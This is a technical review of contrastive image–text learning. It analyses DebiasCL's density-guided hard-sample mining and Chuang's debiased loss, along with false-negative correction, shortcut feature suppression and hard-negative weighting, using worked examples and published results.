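Two contrastive losses train the model to match pictures with texts. The random-sample loss uses all the posts in a batch, which training draws at random. The hard-sample loss uses only the posts that density-guided mining selects. This selection has four steps:

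1. Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also traces each object's outline, finds the objects in every image.
2. The system computes each image's density score, $d = n/p$, where $n$ is the number of detected objects and $p$ is the image's size in pixels.
3. It sorts the batch from the highest score to the lowest.
4. It keeps the first $N$ image–text pairs and computes a second contrastive loss on them.

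Xin Zhang and colleagues used batches of 16 and set $N$ to 4 or 5. They weighted the labelling, random-sample and hard-sample losses 1:1:2, so the total is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{random}} + 2L_{\text{hard}}.$$

Both contrastive losses use the debiased form, which changes how negatives count toward the loss but doesn't affect which posts are mined. DebiasCL uses the density score only during training, because labeling a new post involves no contrastive loss or mining.

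The second loss also compares each picture with fewer texts, four or five instead of the 16 in the full batch. If all the texts are equally similar to the picture, the standard contrastive loss is the logarithm of their number, which is 2.77 for 16, 1.61 for five and 1.39 for four. Having fewer texts to choose from makes the "hard" task easier, but all the negatives now come from posts with dense pictures, so crowding alone is less useful for telling them apart.

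### A batch worked by hand

The following invented batch has eight posts, and the mining keeps two of them, the same proportion as four out of 16. The count mismatch is the difference between the number of detected objects and the number of names in the text.

| Picture | Names | Objects | Size in pixels | Density (× 10⁻⁵) | Count mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four friends at a concert | 4 | 4 | 400 × 300 | 3.33 | 0 |
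| Dinner table | 1 | 9 | 640 × 480 | 2.93 | 8 |
| Small portrait | 1 | 1 | 200 × 200 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Street scene | 1 | 7 | 800 × 600 | 1.46 | 6 |
| Political rally | 2 | 10 | 1024 × 768 | 1.27 | 8 |
| Football team | 1 | 12 | 1200 × 800 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Cat, with a text about two politicians | 2 | 1 | 600 × 400 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Blank image | 1 | 0 | 500 × 500 | 0 | 1 |

The rally image has 10 objects in 1024 × 768 = 786,432 pixels, or about 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ objects per pixel. The concert image has 4 objects in 120,000 pixels, or about 3.33 × 10⁻⁵ objects per pixel. Mining selects the concert and the dinner table.

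The concert is an odd choice for a method meant to deal with mismatched numbers, because the text names all four friends and the picture shows exactly four people. The football team has the largest mismatch but ranks sixth. The formula includes the number of objects but not the number of names, so it can't distinguish a crowded picture whose text has many names from one whose text has few.

The number of objects could still be a reasonable stand-in for the mismatch if nearly all posts had about the same number of names. In the two training sets that Zhang, Wei and colleagues used, tweets average fewer than two names, so a picture with ten objects will usually have a large mismatch. Dividing the number of objects by the number of pixels weakens this connection. In the example, ranking by the number of objects alone would have selected the football team and the rally, with mismatches of 11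 and 8.

The cat picture comes second to last. Mining will seldom select such a post, because a picture with one object has a low density unless the picture is very small. The random-sample loss does include the post, but it uses the cat picture as the positive for the text about the politicians. Training therefore pulls the picture and the text together, even though the picture has nothing to do with the names.

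Real data also contains blank images. Zhang, Wei and colleagues note that the original Twitter-2017 dataset replaces missing pictures with a uniform empty image. A detector should find no objects in it, so the post gets a density of zero and stays out of the mined set.

### The effect of image size

Halving a photograph's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so if the detector still finds the same objects, the density is four times as high for the same scene. The number of pixels depends on factors such as the camera, the cropping and the version of the file that was downloaded, none of which makes a name harder to recognise.

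How much this matters depends on when the program reads the image's size. xinzcode, a GitHub account, lists a Python repository called DebiasCL as the code for the paper, and the order of two steps in such code would decide between quite different rankings:

- **Size read before resizing.** The ranking is the one in the table, and small files have an advantage.
- **Size read after resizing to a fixed square.** Image networks such as ResNet commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. Every picture then has 50,176 pixels, and ranking by density is the same as ranking by the number of objects.
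- **Size read after resizing for the detector.** Common versions of Mask R-CNN scale the shorter side to 800 pixels and keep the proportions. A picture with sides in the ratio 4:3 then has about 853,000 pixels and one in the ratio 3:2 has 960,000, so the number of objects largely decides the ranking.

In the last two cases, "density" would essentially be a count, so the name would be misleading. A count would also better measure the problem that Xin Zhang and colleagues describe.

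The object count can be wrong. A detector gives each box a confidence value, and the program counts only the boxes above a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a higher count. A detector trained on the MS-COCO classes won't count a flag or a podium. Detectors also tend to miss overlapping people, so the count is least reliable in the crowded pictures that the mining is supposed to find.

Research on how hard images are for people gives little support for dividing by the number of pixels. *How hard can it be?* (2017) estimated how hard it is to find objects in a picture from the time people took to search for them. One of its simple baselines was image area, on the assumption that larger images are harder to search. The density score divides by area, which implies the opposite. Another baseline, image file size, had a correlation of only 0.106 with the difficulty for people, and dividing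 it by image area didn't improve the result.

*iQPP* (2023), a benchmark for predicting how well an image will work as a search query, includes a score that divides the number of objects by the average area of their bounding boxes. The score is based on an earlier finding that objects tend to be harder to find in a picture when there are more of them or when they cover less of it.

This score reverses the order of the concert and the rally. Suppose each person at the concert fills 10% of the picture on average and each object at the rally fills 2%. The concert then scores 4/0.10 = 40 and the rally 10/0.02 = 500. Because the areas are shares of the picture, resizing the files doesn't change either score. If the areas were in pixels, a smaller copy of a picture would again score higher.

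Neither measure was designed for recognising names. A person may need a long time to find a bottle in a picture of a rally, but a model may still learn from that picture that "Jordan" is a politician.

### How much weight crowded images get

Crowded images have a large influence on the matching task because of the loss weights and the small size of the mined set. Suppose each contrastive loss is an average over its posts. With a batch of 16, each post has a weight of 1/16 = 0.0625 in the random-sample loss. If $N$ is 4, each mined post gets an additional 2/4 = 0.5, for a total of 0.5625, which is nine times the weight of an unselected post. If $N$ is 5, the total is 0.4625, or 7.4 times the weight. If the losses were sums instead, a mined post would have three times the weight of the others.

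Mining takes place within each batch, so there is no fixed density above which a post is selected. A post makes the top four if at most three of the other 15 are denser. If it is denser than a share $u$ of all posts, and training shuffles the data before every pass, the probability of this is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{15}{k}(1-u)^k u^{15-k}.$$

The table shows the results, along with the average weight over many passes, again assuming that the losses are averages.

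| Share of posts that are less dense | Probability of selection | Weight relative to a post that is never selected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 46% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 94% | 8.6 |

Over a whole training run, density-guided mining is thus nearly equivalent to giving each post a fixed weight based on its picture's density rank. A post in the middle of the ranking gets almost no extra weight, while one near the top gets it in nearly every pass. The extra weight applies only to the loss for matching pictures with texts, not to the labelling loss, so object density affects the predicted labels only through the representations that the tasks share.

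### Hard images and hard negatives

Contrastive learning usually uses "hard" in a different sense, for negatives that lie close to the anchor. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* that these negatives are the most useful. In their method, a negative's weight therefore depends on the anchor it is compared with and changes as the model learns.

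Suppose the anchor is the picture of the political rally. The text of a post about a different rally would probably be a hard negative, and the text about the dinner would be an easy one. For a picture of a restaurant, the dinner text would be the harder one. Once the model has learned to tell the two rallies apart, the text about the other rally is no longer a hard negative.

The density score depends on none of this. The dinner picture has a score of 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ whatever text it is compared with, and the score stays the same throughout training. The other pictures in the batch affect whether the mining selects it, but the model's mistakes on it do not, so a sparse picture that the model keeps matching with the wrong text gets no extra weight.

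The loss still depends on how well the model matches each pair, because in the standard contrastive loss, the pull on the positive is proportional to one minus the positive's share of the total. If a mined picture already gives its own text 99% of the total, that factor is 0.01, and even nine times the weight only raises it to 0.09. For a sparse picture whose text has a 50% share, the factor is 0.5 without any extra weight. Mining by density therefore puts less emphasis on posts the model has already learned than the weights alone suggest, but it doesn't select posts by whether the model gets them wrong.

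A score that doesn't depend on the model has some advantages. It can be computed once, before training starts, and the quality of the model's early representations doesn't affect it. It also avoids the problem that Fazla and Hashemi found with loss-based difficulty scores, because the model's reliance on a background can't change the number of objects that a separate detector finds.

For the same reason, density can't show whether a post follows a spurious correlation or breaks it. If most crowded pictures in the training data appear with people's names, most of the mined posts will too. A crowded picture that appears with a place name would be more useful for weakening that link, but the density score gives both kinds of post the same priority.

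## What does the debiased contrastive loss correct?

DebiasCL combines its mining with a contrastive loss that Xin Zhang and colleagues call debiased. The term comes from Chuang and colleagues, whose 2020 loss corrects for false negatives, which are samples treated as negatives even though they match the anchor.

### Deriving the correction

The derivation assumes that every item belongs to a hidden class, such as pictures of dogs in the snow, and that an anchor and its positive share a class. Ideally, all negatives would come from other classes. Chuang and colleagues call the loss computed with such negatives the unbiased loss. Computing it requires labels, which contrastive training usually doesn't have.

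Let $\eta$ be the probability that a random item belongs to the anchor's class. The distribution of random items, $p$, is then a mixture of same-class items, $p^+$, and other-class items, $p^-$:

$$p = \eta\, p^+ + (1-\eta)\, p^-.$$

Training can sample from $p$ by drawing random items and from $p^+$ by using positives. It can't sample from $p^-$, but solving the equation for it gives

$$p^- = \frac{p - \eta\, p^+}{1-\eta}.$$

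The same subtraction works for averages. The standard contrastive loss scores each candidate by dividing its cosine similarity to the anchor by the temperature $\tau$ and exponentiating the result. If random items have an average score of 2.5, same-class items average 5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then other-class items must average (2.5 − 0.1 × 5)/0.9 ≈ 2.22.

In practice, the averages come from $N$ random items $u_i$ and $M$ positives $v_j$. The estimated average score of a true negative for anchor $x$ is

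$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{c(x,u_i)/\tau} - \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{c(x,v_j)/\tau}\right),\ e^{-1/\tau}\right\}.$$

The second entry is a floor. A cosine similarity is never below −1, so no true average can be below $e^{-1/\tau}$, but an estimate from a few samples can be, and it can even be negative. The debiased loss puts $N$ times this estimate where the standard loss has the sum over the negatives:

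$$L = -\log\frac{e^{c(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{c(x,x^+)/\tau} + N g}.$$

Suppose the positive has a score of 5 and four negatives have scores that add up to 10. The standard loss is −log(5/15) = 1.10. With $\eta = 0.1$, the corrected sum is 4 × 2.22 = 8.89, and the loss falls to −log(5/13.89) = 1.02.

Replacing the sum by $N$ times an average is exact only for infinitely many negatives. Chuang and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms, one shrinking as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the other as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of positives. At a temperature of 1, with 256 negatives, one positive and $\eta = 0.1$, the negatives contribute about 0.39 to the bound and the single positive about 0.62. This fits their finding that even one additional positive per anchor noticeably improved accuracy on STL10, an image dataset with ten labelled classes.

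### How the subtraction changes training

Most of the original experiments used a single positive, which appears both in the numerator and in the subtraction. If $P$ is its score and $S$ is the sum of the negatives' scores, the two losses above the floor are

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{S}{P}\right), \qquad L_{\text{debiased}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{S/P - N\eta}{1-\eta}\right).$$

Both depend only on the ratio $S/P$. For a single anchor, the correction therefore can't change the direction in which training moves the similarities, only the strength. In the example, every movement becomes 20% stronger. If the four negatives have scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the first is a false negative, its share of the push rises from 33% to 40%. The loss pushes it away harder than before because it doesn't distinguish false negatives from true ones.

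The floor makes a second difference. Once the estimate falls to it, the debiased loss stops pushing the negatives away, whereas the standard loss keeps pushing. In the example, at a temperature of 0.5, this happens when the four scores add up to about 2.5, the sum expected if a tenth of the negatives matched the anchor as well as the positive does and the rest pointed in the opposite direction from the anchor. With one positive, any benefit must therefore come from this stopping point and from the changed balance between anchors. With several positives, the subtraction also brings in new items, so the simple relation between the two losses no longer holds.

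*I-Con* (2025), which presents a common framework for many representation-learning methods, criticises the correction on other grounds. In the standard loss, the shares of all candidates add up to 100%, but in the corrected example the positive has 5/13.89 = 36% and the negatives have 10/13.89 = 72%, which makes 108%. The shares no longer form a probability distribution, which makes the method harder to extend to clustering or supervised tasks. *I-Con* leaves the shares uncorrected and instead builds the uncertainty into the targets, so that the positive's target share is below 100%.

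### The results of 2020

Chuang and colleagues first tested their loss with SimCLR, which creates a positive by cropping or recolouring the anchor image. They trained an encoder, froze it and measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort the encoder's vectors into classes. On STL10, the correction raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points.

On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6% with $\eta = 0.01$, the true probability if the classes are equally common. With $\eta = 0.005$, it was 73.86%. A smaller gain than on STL10 is expected, since only about one random negative in 100 is false. For sentence vectors, the correction improved results on four of six tasks. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.9% on product reviews but fell from 76.8% to 76.2% on movie reviews. None of these experiments matched images with texts.

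The theory also assumes that all classes are about equally common, so that one value of $\eta$ suits every anchor. Chuang and colleagues found improvements on datasets with unequal class frequencies and concluded that the loss is robust to this imbalance.

### Uneven classes in image–text data

Results on medical images cast doubt on that robustness. In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 234,073 chest X-rays and their reports. Common findings, such as an enlarged heart, each appear in 10–25% of the reports, while many others are rare. The negatives sampled for a sentence about an enlarged heart will therefore often include false negatives, but those for a sentence about a rare kind of collapsed lung almost never will. When Wang and colleagues used the same $\eta$ for every sample and raised it, the model got better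 at classifying common conditions and worse at retrieving the right item for rarer descriptions.

Their solution gives each text its own $\eta$, based on the probability $p_{\text{LM}}$ that a language model assigns to the text:

$$\eta(x) = a \cdot p_{\text{LM}}(x)^k.$$

They chose $a = 0.2$ and $k = 0.35$ by trying different values. A sentence with a probability of one in a hundred then gets an $\eta$ of 0.04, and a sentence with a probability of one in a million gets 0.0016. In the example with scores of 5 and 10, the corrected sums are 9.58 and 9.98, so the rare sentence gets almost no correction.

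The table shows some of their results. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The grounding contrast measures how much better a sentence matches the part of the image it describes than it matches the rest of the image. The median rank is the median position of the correct item in the retrieval results, so lower is better.

| Treatment of false negatives | Classification AUC | Grounding contrast | Median rank |
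|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1.40 | 115 |
| Remove negatives with similar texts | 0.84 | 1.39 | 112 |
| Constant η = 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 104 |
| Constant η = 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 111 |
| η from the language model | 0.86 | 1.49 | 104 |

The individual values match or slightly beat the better constant in every column. Most of the benefit is that one model no longer has to trade classification performance for retrieval performance. A little of the gain may come from having two settings to tune instead of the constant's one.

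In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed some of the images from five of the ten classes in CIFAR10, another image collection, and gave the loss the true class probabilities. This beat both the standard loss and constant corrections. But when the classes were nearly equal in size, all the losses, including the standard one, reached similar accuracy. Chuang and colleagues derived their loss for equal classes, so one would expect a clear gain there. Wang and colleagues used a smaller encoder than Chuang and colleagues did and trained it for fewer passes, which may explain part of the difference.

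Social media posts are probably at least as uneven as X-ray reports. Many posts in a dataset may be about the same cup final, while a post about a village fair is the only one on its subject. A constant $\eta$ would correct too little for the cup final posts and too much for the village fair post.

### Treating the negatives as unlabelled

Chuang's derivation treats the negatives as a random sample of all the data. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction*, object that training has already set the anchor's known positives aside, so the remaining items contain fewer matches than the full data. They regard the remaining items as unlabelled, with a distribution $p^u$, and obtain

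$$p^- = \frac{1-\eta c}{1-\eta}\,p^u - \frac{\eta(1-c)}{1-\eta}\,p^+,$$

where $c$ is the share of all matching items that training already knows to be positives. If $c$ is 0, this is Chuang's formula, and if $c$ is 1, there is nothing left to subtract. With $c = 0.2$, the corrected sum in the example is 9.11 instead of 8.89.

They compared the two corrections on image classification, using SimCLR and MoCo, another contrastive method. The figures are percentages of correctly classified images.

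| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.44 | 64.94 | 80.50 |
| SimCLR, Chuang's correction | 90.21 | 66.55 | 82.17 |
| SimCLR, correction for unlabelled items | 92.14 | 68.14 | 85.62 |
| MoCo | 85.62 | 66.38 | 89.13 |
| MoCo, Chuang's correction | 88.36 | 67.31 | 91.87 |
| MoCo, correction for unlabelled items | 90.98 | 71.21 | 93.68 |

With SimCLR, Chuang's correction gained 1.67 points on STL10, less than half of the 4.26 originally reported, and did slightly worse than no correction on CIFAR10. The newer correction did better throughout, but its theory doesn't fully explain why. In a large dataset, the anchor's own positive is one of thousands of matching items, so $c$ should be close to zero and the two formulas should be nearly the same. The newer correction's advantage may come partly from having another setting to adjust.

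Both formulas still subtract an average. *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) instead weights each candidate by how likely it is to be a true negative, which it estimates from the rank of the candidate's score and how good the encoder is. Suppose the encoder scores a true match above a mismatch 90% of the time and one candidate in ten is a false negative. The paper's formulas then give a candidate at the 66th percentile of the scores a 90% chance of being a true negative, and one at the 98th percentile a 59% chance.

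This can reduce the push on a particular false negative, which Chuang's loss with one positive can't do. But a hard negative also has a high score, so it loses weight too. Liu and colleagues add a separate setting to give hard negatives more weight, and Robinson, Chuang and colleagues had earlier extended the debiased loss with a hardness parameter.

### False negatives in multimodal embedding models

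Most training methods for recent multimodal embedding models, which turn images, texts or combinations of them into vectors, aim to identify false negatives one by one. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a negative from the loss if its similarity to the positive exceeds a threshold. *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (2025) applies a threshold to the negative's similarity to the anchor instead. *U-MARVEL* (2025) filters deliberately selected hard negatives in a similar way, and reports that training on all of them often makes the model collapse, because some are valid matches that the dataset doesn't list. *From Generator to Embedder* (2025) describes such thresholds as fragile.

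*SentZero* (2026) finds false negatives in chest X-ray data by comparing text. If a sentence from one patient's report also appears among the texts for another patient's image, the method treats that image and the sentence as a false negative. This check doesn't rely on the model's own similarities, but it misses matches that are worded differently. The method keeps each false negative in the contrastive loss and adds a second loss that pulls the image regions most similar to the sentence towards it.

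*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training strategies under the same conditions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B and measured how often its top answer was correct, averaged over 36 datasets. They first tuned the baseline, which uses the standard contrastive loss. A better learning rate and more trainable parameters raised its score from 59.8 to 65.1, a bigger gain than any of the eight strategies later added.

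Correcting for false negatives alone did not help. GloFND, which removes negatives above a threshold estimated for each item, scored 64.3. A method that only reduces the weight of suspected false negatives scored 65.0. FALCON, which learns to build batches with a suitable balance of hard and false negatives, scored 64.8, although *FALCON* (Kim, Shim and Lee, 2025) had found significant improvements with three other models.

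The exception was B3, which scored 69.0. It uses a separate, pretrained model to rank the candidates for each anchor and excludes the highest-ranked ones as possible false negatives. It then builds batches from groups of items that are hard negatives for one another. Performance fell when Li and colleagues removed the treatment of false negatives, the mining or the batch construction. Their explanation is that filtering alone also discards useful hard negatives without replacing them.

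Li and colleagues also had a language model judge 7,200 of the answers. For the baseline, 67.1% matched the listed answer and another 8.2% were valid but not listed in the dataset, so about a quarter of the apparent errors were false negatives in the test itself. With GloFND, the share of plausible but wrong answers rose from 17.2% to 18.8%, which fits the explanation that it had lost hard negatives. The eight strategies did not include Chuang's subtraction, so these results apply to filtering and reweighting, not directly to the 2020 loss.

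### The loss printed for DebiasCL

The formula that Xin Zhang and colleagues print for DebiasCL lacks the subtraction. It has the form of the unbiased loss, which Chuang and colleagues define as the goal of their derivation:

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{c(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{c(x,x^+)/\tau} + \frac{Q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{c(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here every $x_i^-$ must come from a different class than the anchor, and $Q$ weights the negatives as a whole. If $Q = N$, the formula is identical to the standard contrastive loss, and only the choice of negatives makes it unbiased. If the negatives are the other posts in the batch, some may match the anchor, and the formula doesn't correct for this. The name labels in MNER data don't solve this problem, since two posts can both contain a person's name and be about different things.

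DebiasCL's code may differ from the formula in its paper, so the omission doesn't show which loss produced the published scores. The code would show this, because a debiased version needs a value for the class probability, a line that subtracts the positive's score from the negatives' sum, and a floor on the result. If the code lacks these, any benefit from this loss in DebiasCL's ablation would not be evidence for Chuang's correction.

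The stated temperature is also puzzling. Xin Zhang and colleagues give it as 10, while Chuang and colleagues used 0.5 for their SimCLR experiments. If the loss divides cosine similarities by 10, all scores lie between $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$ and $e^{0.1} = 1.11$. With six negatives, the lowest possible loss is then log(1 + 6$e^{-0.2}$) = 1.78, reached when the positive points in the same direction as the anchor and all negatives point the opposite way. The highest is 2.12. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss can range from 0.10 to 5.80.

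Such a flat loss gives the encoders little training signal. It also treats hard and easy negatives almost alike, because it pushes the most similar negative away at most 1.22 times as strongly as the least similar one. Even the proper correction would barely change the loss. If the positive has a cosine similarity of 1, the six negatives have a similarity of 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the subtraction lowers the loss from 1.86 to 1.85.

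A temperature of 10 would make more sense if the program compared vectors without first scaling them to length 1, since their dot products can then be much larger than 1. It would also make sense if the program multiplied the dot products by 10 instead of dividing by it, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.1.

If the code includes the subtraction, the small mined set causes another problem. Four mined posts leave three negatives for each anchor. With $\eta = 0.1$, there is a 73% chance that none of the three is a false negative, but the loss subtracts the same share of the positive's score every time. The correction is therefore wrong in most individual batches, even though it is right on average over many.

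The loss also doesn't suit the problem that Xin Zhang and colleagues want it to solve, which is objects of the wrong type. In the post with the cat and the two politicians, the mistake is in the positive pair. A debiased loss assumes that positives are correct and uses them to estimate what matching items look like. When the negative term is above its floor and there is one positive, the debiased loss would pull the cat and the politicians together more strongly than the standard loss does.

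### What happens to spurious features

The debiased loss corrects for wrongly chosen negatives, but it does not identify or remove spurious visual features. Like the standard loss, it takes similarities as input, and the only input it adds is the class probability.

Even the unbiased loss, in which every negative is a true negative, rewards the shortcut. An encoder that places every dog picture near the frisbee captions still separates the positives from true negatives about horses or pasta. Chuang and colleagues note that biases in the data can carry over into the representation, and that their method may be affected by them much as standard contrastive learning is.

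The correction might also indirectly make encoders rely less on irrelevant features. An encoder has to use some difference between two pictures of dogs in the snow, such as the lighting, to push them apart. A loss that stops pushing earlier makes such details less useful for reducing the loss. The experiments on the correction measured accuracy on tasks such as classification and retrieval, but did not test for this effect.

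Similarity-based filters could make a shortcut worse. For the photograph of two dogs without a frisbee, the correct caption has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and "Two dogs with a frisbee" has 0.5. A filter that drops every negative with a similarity above 0.45 would remove the frisbee caption as a suspected false negative. But it is a true negative, and the only one in that batch that penalises the encoder for ignoring whether a frisbee is present.

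## How do harder negatives change what a model learns?

An encoder can't use the dogs or the snow to tell the frisbee caption from the correct one, so training harder on such negatives should make it represent the frisbee. Robinson, Sun and colleagues found that harder negatives improve features an encoder had neglected but worsen features it had represented well. This trade-off is also relevant to density-guided mining, which trains harder on crowded pictures.

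### Why the loss permits shortcuts

Feature suppression occurs when a model uses some predictive features while its representation discards others. In the exact definition given by Robinson, Sun and colleagues, an encoder suppresses a feature if its vectors have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values always produce vectors in separate regions. If an encoder suppresses shape, the vectors for circles and squares fill the same regions in the same proportions, so nobody could infer the shape from a vector.

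They prove that, for any feature, an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof uses an idealised setting. Every picture combines several independent features, each of them uniform over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and the number of negatives goes to infinity. After subtracting constants, the loss then becomes

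$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The first term is lowest when the anchor and its positive get the same vector, and the second when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

An encoder that outputs only a picture's colour minimises both terms of the loss. The first term is zero because two versions of the same picture have the same colour, and the second is at its minimum because the colours are uniform over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only the shape has the same loss for the same reasons, even though the first encoder suppresses shape and the second distinguishes it.

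Better optimisation therefore can't rule out suppression, but the proof doesn't show which of the two encoders training will find. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes suppression largely to small embeddings and poor augmentations (the altered copies that serve as positives), combined with a bias towards simple solutions. In its experiments with handwritten digits, larger embeddings reduced suppression. This fits the proof, in which one feature is enough to fill the output space. A smooth encoder with a larger output would need several features to fill it.

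### When a lower loss means worse features

Robinson, Sun and colleagues looked for this effect in two artificial datasets. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures. Each STL-digits image shows nine copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph from STL10. The researchers used SimCLR to train 33 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict each feature from the vectors.

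Encoders with a lower loss had lower error rates for colour and digits but higher error rates for shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. When the training task was too easy, a classifier recognised objects less accurately from the trained encoder's vectors than from an untrained encoder's. This is probably because colour and digits are easier to detect and served as shortcuts. A classifier can identify colour well even from an untrained encoder's vectors.

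The correlation partly reflects differences in how the encoders were trained. Their temperatures and emphasis on hard negatives varied, but Robinson, Sun and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. This favoured an encoder trained at 0.5 with ordinary negatives, because it had trained on that same loss. They also left out the colour changes that SimCLR normally applies to its positives, which would have made colour less reliable for matching. The experiment shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee good features, but it doesn't show that reducing a given encoder's loss would make its shape features worse.

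*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes a more controlled experiment, with digits laid over ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digits in the training set rose, contrastive encoders became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects. A network trained directly on the object labels was almost unaffected, which shows that the objects were still recognisable beneath the digits. They had become less necessary for contrastive training because the encoders could use the digits to match images.

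### Planted shortcuts in image–text pairs

The experiments above match images with images. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) planted shortcuts in pairs of images and captions. They gave every picture in Flickr30k and MS-COCO a unique number, printed it across the top in handwritten digits and added it to the end of each caption (for example, "1 0 1 9 9 2"). They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++ from scratch.

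When the test pairs also had numbers, both models matched them perfectly. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model ranked a correct caption first when the test pairs had no numbers.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Trained with numbers and latent target decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
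| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP had useful features from its original training, but fine-tuning damaged them so much that it scored lower on retrieval overall than CLIP without fine-tuning.

Bleeker and colleagues also ran a control in which the numbers appeared only in the pictures or only in the captions. CLIP's scores didn't fall, and those of VSE++ fell slightly at most. Covering part of the picture with numbers therefore did little harm. The scores collapsed only when the numbers appeared in both the pictures and the captions, where the model could use them to match the two.

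A unique number is a much stronger cue than any ordinary object because it identifies every pair with certainty, whereas a frisbee identifies only the pairs that involve frisbees. Bleeker and colleagues therefore tested weaker shortcuts by drawing the numbers at random from a limited range, so that several pairs in a batch could share one. The smaller the range, the less the models' performance fell when the numbers were removed. The degree of suppression thus depends on the strength of the cue. When the cue is weak, training rewards the encoder more for representing the rest of the picture.

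Latent target decoding, the remedy in the last column, adds a second loss. It trains a decoder to take the caption's vector and reconstruct the vector that a separate language model assigns to the same caption. A caption vector that contains only the number isn't enough for this reconstruction. The remedy raised both models' scores, but they remained far below the scores from training without numbers.

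Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training can't produce ideal image vectors when a picture has several captions. In their example, one caption mentions two boats and a red car, and another mentions the boats and a car on a street. An image vector with only the information needed for the first caption omits the street. Their theorem assumes that training reduces the vector to this minimum for one caption at a time. In practice, training also pairs the picture with its other captions, which puts some pressure on the encoder to represent both the colour and the street.

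### Giving hard negatives more weight

Standard training gives every negative in the batch the same chance to affect the loss, even if the encoder separates most of them from the anchor easily. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues replace the distribution of random items, $p$, with one tilted towards items close to the anchor:

$$q_\beta(u) \propto e^{\beta c(x,u)/\tau}\, p(u).$$

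Here $c(x,u)$ is again the cosine similarity between the anchor and a candidate, and $\beta$ controls hardness. At $\beta = 0$, every item keeps its original probability. Increasing $\beta$ shifts probability towards items more similar to the anchor.

Drawing samples from this distribution would complicate training, so the method draws random items as before and gives each of them an importance weight:

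$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta c(x,u_i)/\tau}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta c(x,u_j)/\tau}}.$$

The weights average 1. The method multiplies each negative's score $e^{c(x,u_i)/\tau}$ by its weight, averages the results, and then subtracts the estimated contribution of false negatives, as in the debiased loss. At $\beta = 0$, all the weights are 1 and the loss is the debiased loss of Chuang and colleagues.

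In the earlier example, the positive scores 5 and the negatives score 5, 3, 1 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the negatives' weights are 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The table shows how much each negative contributes to the weighted sum.

| Score of the negative | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |

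With a class probability of 0.1, the loss for this anchor rises from 1.02 to 1.32 and 1.47. As $\beta$ grows, the two easy negatives come to have almost no effect on the loss.

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues found that hard-negative weighting clearly improved accuracy on several image datasets. On STL10, it beat SimCLR by 7.3 points and the best version of the debiased loss by 3.2 points. On CIFAR100, the gains were 3.0 and 1.9 points. On tinyImageNet, SimCLR reached 53.4%, the debiased loss 53.7% and hard-negative weighting 57.0%. On CIFAR10, the gain was small and disappeared with larger numbers of negatives.

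The method also sped up training, reaching SimCLR's final accuracy on STL10 after 60 passes through the data instead of 400. This is probably because many of the comparisons in standard training use easy negatives, which hardly change the encoder.

In sentence models, hard-negative weighting matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks. But combining it with the correction for false negatives caused numerical problems, so these models used the weighting alone.

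### More false negatives among the hard ones

An item that matches the anchor in meaning will usually lie close to it, so favoring similar items also favors false negatives. Suppose one candidate in ten is a false negative with a score of 5 and every true negative has a score of 2.22. The probability of drawing a false negative from the tilted distribution is then 10% at $\beta = 0$, 20% at $\beta = 1$, 36% at $\beta = 2$ and 74% at $\beta = 4$.

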